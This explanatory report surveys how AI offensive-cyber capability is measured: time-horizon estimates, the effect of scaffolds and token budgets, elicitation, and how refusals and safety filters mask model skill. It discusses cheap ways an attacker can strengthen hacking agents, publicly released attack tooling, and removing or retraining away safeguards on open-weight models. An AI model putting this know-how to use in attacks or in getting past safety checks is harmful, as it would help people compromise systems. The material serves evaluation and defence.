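The first-solve time is how long the fastest team in a contest took to submit the flag, and it takes no extra work to collect. Peters (2025) used Cybench's first-solve times in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* but pointed out that a team may work on several challenges at once or leave one until later, so these times don't show how long the team spent on each challenge. The first-solve time is also the best of many attempts by very good teams, and a typical expert would usually need longer.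 Evaluators who use it will therefore tend to underestimate how much expert work a model can replace.

Timing experts avoids most of these problems. The evaluator hires professionals, gives them the same task as the agent and measures how long they take. This is expensive, particularly for tasks that last a working day or more. Experts also differ in speed, and AISI warns that other people might have been faster or slower than the ones it timed. If an expert gives up, the evaluator has no finishing time to record, and dropping that attempt would make the task look easier than it is.

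The cheapest option is to ask experts to estimate how long a task would take. Their estimates may be wrong, and there is no measured time to check them against. Peters, a software engineer who did his study as a hobby, had to estimate times for four of his five sets of tasks, mostly with help from an AI model. He relied on the model more for longer and more complex tasks, where errors affect the results most.

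Another approach is to test who can solve a challenge at all. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that both novices and technically skilled participants found the harder CTF challenges very difficult. Neither group could solve some challenges, even with help from 2025 chatbots. A result like this may be more useful than a time in hours for judging whether AI lets new people carry out attacks, but it is harder to turn into a numerical scale.

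The time a task takes people does not perfectly predict whether an agent will succeed. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. For example, a model can read thousands of lines of code in moments, so a task that takes a person hours because of the reading may be easy for an agent. Human time works as a scale only if longer tasks are usually harder for models too.

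### From success rates to a time horizon

The time horizon summarises a model's results in one number. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, developed the method for software tasks, and Peters, AISI and others have applied it to hacking.

The idea comes from exam design. In item response theory, each student has an ability and each question a difficulty, and the gap between the two determines the chance of a correct answer. METR replaced the difficulty of the question with the time a person needs for the task. The resulting formula for the probability P that a model succeeds is:

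P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^(b / ln 2))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. The slope b controls how quickly P falls as tasks get longer.

The meaning of b is clearer from the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging the formula gives:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −b × log₂(t/h)

Each time the task length doubles, log₂(t/h) rises by 1 and the logarithm of the odds of success falls by b. If b is 0.7, each doubling roughly halves the odds. The evaluator runs the model on tasks of many lengths, records each success and failure, and fits h and b to the results.

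For a model with a horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 0.7, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Time an expert needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 22.5 minutes | 89% |
| 45 minutes | 80% |
| 1.5 hours | 67% |
| 3 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 33% |
| 12 hours | 20% |

To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The odds are then 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. This gives 1.386 = −b × log₂(t/h), so:

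80% horizon = h × 2^(−1.386/b)

With h = 3 hours and b = 0.7, the 80% horizon is about 46 minutes. With a steeper slope of b = 1.4, it is about an hour and a half. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have considerably different 80% horizons, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

*BRIDGE* (2026) found a similar drop using a method that estimates human time from how well models do on each task. At an 80% success rate, even the most recent models it covered could mostly manage only tasks that take a person less than an hour. The 50% horizon doubled about every six months, and the 80% horizon doubled at a similar rate. We would expect this from the formula if b stays the same, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

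*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that an agent's time horizon is not how long it can work unattended. An agent with a three-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person three hours in ten minutes, or work on it all night and fail. The horizon also applies only to tasks like those in the test. A model that completes half of a set of three-hour CTF challenges would not necessarily complete half of all three-hour jobs in a real attack.

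To measure progress, evaluators plot the horizons of the most capable models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve to find how long the horizon takes to double. The curve is based on only a few models, and a single result can be unreliable. In Peters's study, the small model o4-mini did slightly better than the larger o3. He checked the logs, found no obvious errors and thought chance was the most likely explanation, because each model had tried each task only once.

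### AISI's narrow task suite

AISI's suite of short challenges, which it calls its narrow cyber suite, has four levels of difficulty: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI describes apprentice-level tasks as typically requiring less than a year of experience and expert-level tasks as requiring ten years or more. Models started completing apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and completed the first expert-level tasks about two years later.

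Scores at different difficulty levels come from runs with different token budgets. In the April 2026 results, AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per run at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two upper ones. Mythos Preview's 73% success rate on expert-level tasks was therefore measured with the larger budget. Newer models had five runs per task.

When estimating time horizons, AISI limits every task to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. These choices keep the results comparable over time, although AISI acknowledges that they understate what models can do. AISI also focuses on a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For example, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks similar to those in the suite that take an expert 16 minutes. If the slope were 0.7, the same model would have a 50% horizon of about an hour.

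AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and the longest takes 12 hours. These six also have few human timings, so the long end of the scale is the least certain.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. The later estimate covers the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared.

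AISI checked whether the newer estimate depended on any particular model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is reassuring about the choice of models, but the check cannot detect errors in the human completion times. If all those times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long but the doubling time would not change. If only the longest tasks had inflated times, the latest models' horizons would be overstated and progress would look faster than it was.

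Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Within the 2.5 million token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit.

Results this good make the horizon almost impossible to estimate. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, the evaluator needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. If the model fails almost no tasks of up to 12 hours, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 200. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. Even with the limit, its estimates for these two models have very large upper error bars.

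Six tasks are also too few to establish how reliable a model is on long tasks in general. If we count each task as one result, succeeding on all six gives a 95% Wilson interval of 61% to 100%, which extends well below the 80% threshold.

AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. This makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's lead comes from a peculiarity of AISI's tasks. However, most of the benchmarks measure how well a model constructs exploits, so they cover only part of what an attacker does.

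### The Lyptus study and other estimates

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study estimated that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With a budget of two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex completed half of the tasks that take an expert about three hours.

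Raising the token budget to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, the same increase would take about ten months of progress.

The table compares the main estimates. METR's figures, as given in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), are for software tasks.

| Study | Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
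|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | 2019 to mid-2025 | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR, software tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, software tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |

The doubling-time estimates that start in 2023 or later are fairly close, at roughly four to six months. AISI's and Lyptus's studies used different tasks, experts and success rates, so their agreement is decent evidence that horizons for hacking tasks have recently doubled about twice a year. The starting date has a large effect, since both Lyptus and METR found much slower growth when they went back to 2019. Some of the change in AISI's estimate from eight months to 4.7 could have a similar cause.

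The older part of the trend is less certain. Peters and Lyptus both went back to GPT-2 (2019), yet Peters's doubling time is only about half of Lyptus's. Early models could do almost nothing on CTF challenges, and Peters gave his two oldest models a score of zero on all of them without running them. Their horizons therefore depend on very short tasks, such as completing a single command, and he mostly estimated how many seconds those tasks take a human.

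The studies disagree even more about how long the horizons are. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of what METR had found for software. Lyptus found a horizon of three hours for models from early 2026, which is 30 times as long as Peters's. At either study's doubling time, eight months of progress would lengthen the horizon only about threefold, so most of the gap must come from how the two studies measured it. Peters based his time estimates on the fastest teams in elite contests and stopped each run after 15 or 25 tool calls. Horizons from different studies are comparable only if the tasks, human times and budgets match.

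In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) listed the single attempts as one limitation of his earlier study and announced that he and a colleague, Jack Payne, were extending it.

Short tasks can still measure models that fail some of them. Lyptus found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, which only their developers can run. AISI made a similar comparison with its narrow suite after the suite's longest tasks had become too easy for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on the suite as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On AISI's longer ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, depending on whether it used the suite's short tasks or the longer ranges.

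## How the scaffold changes the score

The same model's success rate can change when an evaluator swaps the scaffold. The effect is clearest on InterCode-CTF's high-school challenges, where published scores rose from 29% to 95% during 2024.

### The rise on InterCode-CTF

In March 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 1.0 model had solved 24 of 81 challenges, a result usually quoted as 29%. In September, the EnIGMA paper reported that its agent had solved 72 of 100. In December, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85, or 95%. That agent, built at Palisade Research, used two OpenAI models, o1-preview to write a plan and GPT-4o to choose actions.

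These percentages are not directly comparable. Palisade left out 15 challenges, mostly because they needed unavailable internet resources. Counting those as failures would lower its score to 81%. Palisade also allowed five attempts at each challenge, whereas *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists EnIGMA's result as having no repeated attempts. Palisade's comparison omits which model EnIGMA used, so readers cannot tell from it how much of EnIGMA's lead over Gemini 1.0 came from the agent's design.

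Palisade's own runs with GPT-4o better separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The benchmark's original scaffold allowed ten actions, showed the model only its last five actions and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. Palisade allowed up to 30 rounds, showed the full history, installed more tools, and had the model write down its reasoning before each action, a method known as ReAct.

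| Setup | Attempts allowed | Challenges solved, out of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, original scaffold | 10 | 43 |
| GPT-4o, Palisade's scaffold | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o with plans by o1-preview, Palisade's scaffold | 5 | 81 |

GPT-4o's scores alone cover almost the whole published range, from 31% to 93%. Retries account for 17 of the additional challenges solved, and the new scaffold accounts for another 36, with half as many attempts. The two additional challenges solved with the stronger planner could easily be due to chance.

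Contamination may also have raised the score. The researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, seven of them within two rounds. They could not tell whether the model had memorized these or the challenges were easy. But GPT-4o had the same training in every row of the table, so memorization alone would not explain why the new scaffold did so much better.

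To find out which parts mattered, they took the configuration that had solved 81 challenges and weakened one part at a time. No single change to the scaffold reduced the number solved by more than eight, perhaps because the other parts made up for the weakened one. Switching from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced it by ten.

### What each part fixes and what it can break

Instructions specify the model's goal, tools and answer format. Without them, a model may refuse the task or write commands that the scaffold cannot run. Switching off a feature that forces GPT-4o's output into a fixed format caused the loss of eight challenges. Zhang and colleagues had their Cybench agent fill in five fields every round: a reflection, a plan, a thought, a log and an action. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts each at the 40 challenges. When the agent wrote only the action, Claude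 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 17.5% to 15.0%, a loss of one challenge, and GPT-4o's fell from 17.5% to 12.5%, a loss of two.

Long instructions take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran five scaffolds on the same challenge, and the first request to the model ranged from 1,600 to 37,800 tokens.

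The simplest command line runs a command and returns its output. That fails when a program needs input over several exchanges, as many challenge servers do. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) describes an agent that can exchange lines with a server one at a time. Interactive tools of this kind were EnIGMA's main innovation. The paper also provides specialist tools, because weak decompilers (programs that turn finished software back into something like source code) had limited models in reverse engineering and exploitation.

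Interactive programs can also hang, as text editors did in the CTFusion researchers' tests. Palisade banned interactive programs to make its agent more reliable. Extra tools may also confuse a model. Zhang and colleagues separately tested a terminal that stays open between commands and a web search tool. The open terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10.0%. With web search, Claude scored 20.0% and GPT-4o scored 15.0%. Each challenge counts for 2.5 percentage points, so GPT-4o's largest drop was only three challenges, but the results suggest that a tool can help one model and hinder another.

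Most scaffolds shorten long outputs so that one command cannot fill the context window. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. But a tight limit may cut off the line that contains the flag, and the agent may then conclude that the file contains nothing useful. Palisade raised the limit from 500 to 3,500 characters.

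A planning step helps an agent that tries things at random or loses track of its goal. Without one, Palisade's agent solved three fewer challenges. A plan written too early can commit the agent to a wrong idea, and Palisade found that planning again partway through improved results. Palisade also tried Tree of Thoughts, in which the agent tests five possible actions, keeps the two most promising and continues from there. It did no better than ReAct with a plan, and it requires resetting the target and repeating all earlier commands for every option, which an attacker could not do on a real network.

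The way a scaffold handles memory determines how much of its history the agent sees. Wei and colleagues observed that a long run eventually exceeds the context window if the scaffold keeps everything. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, which shortens the earlier record so that the agent can continue. On one hour-long challenge, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw one scaffold compact its record three times, another once, and two not at all.

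Compaction may remove a detail before its relevance is clear. Singer and colleagues point out that a clue from one machine may become meaningful only after several commands on another. Their system stores its findings in a database that the model can query. But the database holds only what the programs that read the command outputs can recognise, so it may miss an unusual clue.

### Retries and agents that improve themselves

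Extra attempts help when an agent fails by chance or spends too long on a bad idea, while extra rounds within an attempt help when the agent needs more time to finish. With the original ten-round limit, Palisade's agents often found a flag but ran out of rounds before submitting it. More rounds do little for an agent that keeps repeating the same failed command, which Wei and colleagues saw often.

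Those researchers asked how much an attacker could improve an agent without outside help. They used one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and split 90 InterCode-CTF challenges into 54 for development and 36 for testing. They tried five changes:

- They allowed more attempts at each challenge.
- They allowed more rounds in each attempt.
- After each failure, the model read the record and rewrote its own prompt.
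- The model redesigned the agent's workflow, using scores on the development challenges.
- They retrained the model on records of 33 successful runs.

The original agent solved 58% of the test challenges on a single attempt. Rewriting the prompt improved the score the most, and by more than simply trying again. It raised the score to above 80%, a relative gain of more than 40%, using the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36.

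The scaffold alone doesn't explain the whole improvement. The higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, while the 58% is for one attempt, so part of the gain comes from retries. Retraining also changes the model, not just the software around it. The results still show that an attacker can improve an agent with modest resources, at least on easy challenges.

Some targets react to failed attempts, for example by locking an account, so Wei and colleagues also compared single attempts, where only changes made before the attack can help.

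### Several agents on one challenge

Dividing work among agents can keep each one's context short and bring in different approaches, but it also introduces the risk that one agent may not pass on what it has found. *D-CIPHER* (2025) describes a system in which a planner gives tasks to other agents, called executors, and only the planner can submit a flag. Because an executor might find the flag and never report it, the researchers count a challenge as solved if the flag appears anywhere in the agents' conversations. A challenge can therefore count as solved even if the system never submitted the flag.

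Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges using the same model, alias2-mini. They chose it partly because a stronger model would have solved the easier challenges in any scaffold. Each scaffold had the same time limit and one run per challenge.

| Scaffold | Type | Challenges solved, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General coding agent | 15 |
| Codex | General coding agent | 15 |
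| Mistral Vibe | General coding agent | 10 |
| GCAI | Small agent for security tasks | 10 |
| CAI | Security framework with few tools | 7 |

The gap between Claude Code's 15 solved challenges and CAI's 7 is probably not due to chance. Their results differed on ten challenges, and Claude Code solved nine of those. If the scaffolds were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. But CAI stopped after 100 rounds or $10, so the gap may reflect those limits as well as its design.

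The researchers then ran four of the scaffolds side by side. The group solved 17 challenges without communication and 19 with a shared file for notes. The researchers conclude that combining different scaffolds works best.

The evidence that the shared notes helped is weak. The paper lists five challenges gained and one lost compared with the silent group, which would bring the total to 21, not 19. CAI solved three of the five gained challenges without reading or writing any notes, so the notes cannot have helped it. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed both the model and CAI. Running varied scaffolds in parallel may well find more flags, but this experiment does not show that cooperation adds much beyond the extra attempts.

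### A layer between the plan and the commands

Singer and colleagues built the clearest example of a scaffold that changes what a model can do. They also created MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each and no active defenders. A run succeeds if the agent captures at least one important asset, such as a protected file or control of a key machine.

They first tested existing systems on ten of the networks, with models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Almost all runs failed. The best system was a plain command line with instructions written with a security expert's help. Depending on the model and network, 47% to 90% of its tasks were irrelevant to the attack, and it carried out 6% to 41% incorrectly. When it got into a machine, it often used fragile methods to control it, and these became less reliable as the attack spread to more machines.

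The Incalmo system separates decisions from execution. The model chooses from five general tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain privileges, look for information, or copy data out. Ordinary programs choose and run the commands, using a library of known exploits where necessary. Another program identifies which machines the agent might be able to reach next.

Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks when it used Incalmo and on three when it used the plain command line. The much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 also succeeded on most networks with Incalmo, so Incalmo made more difference than the size of the model.

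This result is weaker evidence of Sonnet 4's hacking skill than it appears. Incalmo's programs carry out the steps that the model had often got wrong, so a success mainly shows that the model can plan an attack when reliable tools execute it. When the researchers replaced those programs with language-model agents, the agents performed the same tasks poorly. Incalmo also limits the model to the actions and known vulnerabilities its designers included, so a model that could find a new vulnerability could not show it unless the designers added a suitable task.

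The 37 networks still matter to defenders, though, because Singer and colleagues published Incalmo's code, and an attacker who uses it does not need a model that can write every command itself.

### Whether elaborate scaffolds still help

Newer models need only a simple loop to do very well on short challenges. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench using ReAct, a command line, Python and automatic compaction. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 94% of its runs, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, which never refused, succeeded in 86%. GPT-5.5's seven failures were all refusals, so a better planner or more tools could hardly have raised its score without also reducing refusals.

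Studies of software engineering, which have varied the scaffold more carefully, mostly point the same way:

- *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 series of coding requests. None of three fuller scaffolds improved the success rate of any model over mini-swe-agent, a minimal one. In five of the twelve comparisons, the fuller scaffold was clearly worse.
- Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found differences of at most eight percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, and most were small enough to be chance. The tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times.
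- *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, concludes that complexity does not predict effectiveness. In one minimal scaffold, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 raised the score from 52.8% to 76.8%, much more than most scaffold changes achieve.

The scaffold sometimes changes the score a lot. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, in which the scaffold changed a single model's score by up to 28 points. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), who work for Alias Robotics, report differences of up to 2.6 times in attack-and-defence contests, depending on how well the scaffold suited the model. In these contests, agents protect their own systems while attacking others.

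The scaffold's effect is less settled for long attacks across several machines. *Cochise* (2026) argues that minimal scaffolds are enough for the strongest models, while smaller models still benefit from layers like Incalmo's when they attack several machines. That fits the results with Haiku 3.5. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed attacks within an hour on two undefended MHBench networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30. But the experiment compared models and defences, not scaffolds, so it doesn't show how much Opus 4.6 would gain from a better scaffold.

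A simple loop with a command line, enough rounds and sensible memory handling is usually sufficient for strong models on short challenges. We don't have an equally good comparison of scaffolds for the strongest models on long attacks, where planning and memory matter more. An evaluator should therefore try more than one scaffold before claiming that such a model cannot complete a long attack.

### Why a score needs a full description

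Scaffolds can change which model looks better. In InterCode-CTF's original scaffold, the older GPT-4 solved 40 of 85 challenges on a single attempt and GPT-4o solved only 26. GPT-4o solved 79 in Palisade's scaffold. In Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied at 17.5% with the standard scaffold, but Claude scored twice as high as GPT-4o with the open terminal. *Mingbird* mentions a study of 66 configurations that also found reversals in model rankings.

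A statement such as "GPT-4o scores 17.5% on Cybench" is therefore incomplete. The score applies to a particular version of the model in a particular scaffold, with its settings, tools, limits on rounds and tokens, and number of attempts. Some evaluators now name both the model and the scaffold in their results. For instance, *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports its top score for "GPT-5.5 with Codex".

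The description also has to include changes that look minor. Reducing the time limit for each command from five minutes to ten seconds lowered the number of challenges Palisade's agent solved by three, as did removing its planning step.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. Too little of it makes a capable model look weak. Turtayev and colleagues recount that Google's Project Zero, a security research team, redesigned the agent for a benchmark that Meta had published with low scores, raising results from 5% to 100% in one category and from 24% to 76% in another. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar gap outside hacking, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

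It is hard to know when to stop improving a scaffold. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has stopped. Of the seven earlier evaluations they reviewed, only two had varied the number of rounds. Even a plateau shows only that more attempts or rounds will not help. Someone might still find a better prompt or tool, as happened repeatedly while Palisade was developing its agent.

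Elicitation can also inflate a score. If the evaluator adjusts the scaffold after seeing which test challenges the agent fails, the scaffold may become fitted to those challenges. Palisade improved its agent over several weeks on the same InterCode-CTF challenges it used for the final result, so the agent's 95% score is probably somewhat higher than it would get on new challenges of equal difficulty. Wei and colleagues avoided this by developing their workflows on one group of challenges and testing them on another.

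### Refusals and switched-off safeguards

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also use separate filters to block such requests. Both can hide a model's skill. Kassianik and colleagues ran each model three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges. They stopped a run at the first refusal they detected and scored it on what the agent had submitted by then. The results below are their percentages converted into numbers of runs.

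| Model | Solved | Refused | Failed for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89 | 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77 | 39 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 106 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 117 | 0 |

Fable 5's score of 0% doesn't measure its ability, because the model refused before using any tools. Sol's 9.4% is nearly as uninformative. Excluding refusals would raise it to 100%, but that would cover only 11 runs, which may have been on the easiest or most harmless-looking challenges.

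After their account passed OpenAI's verification check, the researchers retested the three GPT-5.6 models. Sol rose from 9.4% to 87.2% and Terra from 65.8% to 85.5%. Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, so something besides refusals probably changed. The researchers warn that the date and OpenAI's systems may also have differed. Still, Sol's increase is hard to explain unless verification removed many of its refusals.

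An evaluator who uses public access may not be able to test a model at all. Singer and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's reasoning models and GPT-5 because a safeguard stopped the models from carrying out attacks. To measure capability, an evaluator needs the developer to provide access without the safeguards. Removing every filter may not be enough, because a model can still refuse tasks if it was trained to.

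A test with safeguards on estimates what a member of the public could get the model to do, although a determined attacker may get around protections that stopped the evaluator. A test with safeguards off estimates what the model could do if they failed. This is especially relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to refuse less. Developers also need results without safeguards to decide how strong those safeguards should be, since a low score with them on could come from either weak skills or effective protection.

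### One fixed scaffold or the strongest available

A fixed, simple scaffold makes scores easier to compare across models. If an evaluator tests every model the same way, a higher score is more likely to reflect a better model than a better prompt. AISI limits its time-horizon runs partly for this reason. A simple scaffold is also easier for others to reproduce, and it leaves less of the attack to prewritten tools.

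A fixed scaffold can still be unfair to some models, though. GPT-4o did poorly in the original InterCode-CTF scaffold, using the same setup as GPT-4. A scaffold may also become outdated. A three-round memory suited the small context windows of 2024, but it would leave much of a newer model's ability unused. Part of the apparent progress between models could then come from how well each one copes with an old scaffold.

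The case for using the strongest scaffold is that attackers can do the same. They don't need to keep their methods comparable with last year's, and Wei and colleagues improved their agent for very little money. If the test is meant to decide whether a model is safe to release, a weak scaffold could make a dangerous model look safe. The strongest result so far is an estimate of the most the model can do, and the true maximum may be higher. That result also depends on how much time and skill the evaluators had, so a rise from one model to the next may partly reflect more work on the scaffold.

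An evaluator can run every model in the same fixed scaffold to measure the trend, and also spend extra effort on the newest model to estimate what an attacker might get from it. Using the same challenges for both shows how much the extra effort added. When the fixed scaffold needs replacing, the evaluator can test a few models in both the old and new versions to see how much of the next change in the trend is due to the new scaffold.

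## How the token budget changes the score

An evaluator who has chosen a scaffold still has to decide when to stop each run. Without a limit, an agent stuck on a challenge could keep trying indefinitely at the evaluator's expense. Evaluators therefore cap one or more of four things:

- Turns, or rounds of the agent's loop, are easy to count, but one turn may produce a single short command and another several pages of reasoning.
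- Tokens track the amount of computation more closely. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, count everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning.
- Time depends partly on how busy the developer's servers are, and a slow program can use up the allowance while the model waits.
- Money allows a comparison between cheap and expensive models, but the same cap buys more work after a price cut.

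When a run reaches a cap, the scaffold stops it and the scorer grades whatever the agent has submitted. In a CTF challenge that is usually nothing, so the run scores 0. Kassianik and colleagues counted every run that exceeded its spending limit as a failure, and they didn't tell the agents about the limit.

A token budget can run out quickly because the model rereads its record every round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The model then processes about 2.5 million tokens in 50 rounds, and a budget of 50 million runs out after about 220. By then the record is about 440,000 tokens long, more than many context windows can hold. Compaction, which replaces earlier rounds with a summary, helps with both problems. McFadyen and colleagues had the model do this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. If each summary were 10,000 tokens long, 50 million tokens would last roughly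 700 rounds.

### Out of tokens or out of ideas

An agent that reaches the token cap before solving the task scores 0, even if it was following a promising lead and might have succeeded with more tokens. It gets the same score as an agent that had run out of useful ideas and would probably have failed anyway.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a run stopped by a fixed step limit as "administratively censored". Statisticians use the same term for patients who are still alive when a medical study ends, because their final outcomes have not been observed. The term applies only if the evaluator sets the limit in advance. If she instead stops the runs that look hopeless, the decision to stop depends on how well the agent was doing.

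An agent that reaches the token cap would not necessarily have succeeded with a larger budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a joint exercise in which government institutes tested two unnamed open-source models. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, one of them, Model E, reached the cap in about 81% of its failed Cybench runs, but doubling the budget barely improved its success rate.

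The records suggest why. Model E wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row in 55% of its runs, and made an identical tool call at least three times in a row in 29%. In one run it repeatedly said it was giving up but failed to end the run. Model F reached the cap in only 19% of its failed Cybench runs, because it often used a tool to give up long before reaching it.

The token cap also affects how to read the Evolve-CTF results, because nearly all the failed runs had used up their tokens. Some of those agents may have been close to a solution, and others may have been making no progress. The best way to find out is to raise the cap.

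Runs with a large budget also reveal what the score would have been with a smaller one. The evaluator records how many tokens each agent had used when it found the flag, then calculates:

success rate at budget t = runs solved within t tokens / all runs

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a challenge. It finds the flag after 0.8, 3, 12 and 38 million tokens in four of them, and never finds it in the fifth. Its success rate is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 80% with 50 million. This calculation assumes that the agent would have acted the same way with a smaller budget, which is reasonable if it doesn't know its budget. Runs stopped at 2.5 million tokens can't be used to calculate the success rate at larger budgets, because they don't show what would have happened later.

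### The AISI and Irregular experiment

Inference scaling is the improvement in a model's performance when it can use more computation while working on a task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, explains that a larger token budget used to make little difference in agent tests. Many models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes, so their scores soon stopped rising.

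AISI and Irregular checked whether this was still true. Each tested leading models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's agents used compaction, and Irregular's used a similar method.

Success rates kept rising as the token budget grew, for both older and newer models, but the newer models gained more. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those typical in the field. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

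The runs were fairly cheap:

| Evaluator | Limit per run | Average cost per run | Most expensive runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 50 million tokens | about $10 | under $60 |
| Irregular, easier challenges | 1,000 turns | under $1 | not stated |
| Irregular, medium and most hard challenges | 1,000 turns | up to $20 | approaching $100 on some harder challenges |

The cost adds up over many tasks and attempts. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 per model.

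The experiment had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and AISI warns that the curves could shift with a larger sample. If its set contained about 70 tasks, 8% would be only five or six tasks. The experiment also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, which suggests that the newer models are better at using a large budget, but part of the gain may depend on how well each model works with compaction.

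### Tests with more models

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, later analysed ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at 71 CTF challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. None of the ten models' scores had levelled off by that limit.

The researchers measured this by comparing the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

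growth at the cap = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

The paper measures the slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and counts anything below 1 as a plateau. With 355 runs per model, just two runs solved in the second half of the token budget are enough to put a model above that threshold. The finding therefore shows that every model could still solve something late in a run, but some of the curves may have been rising very slowly.

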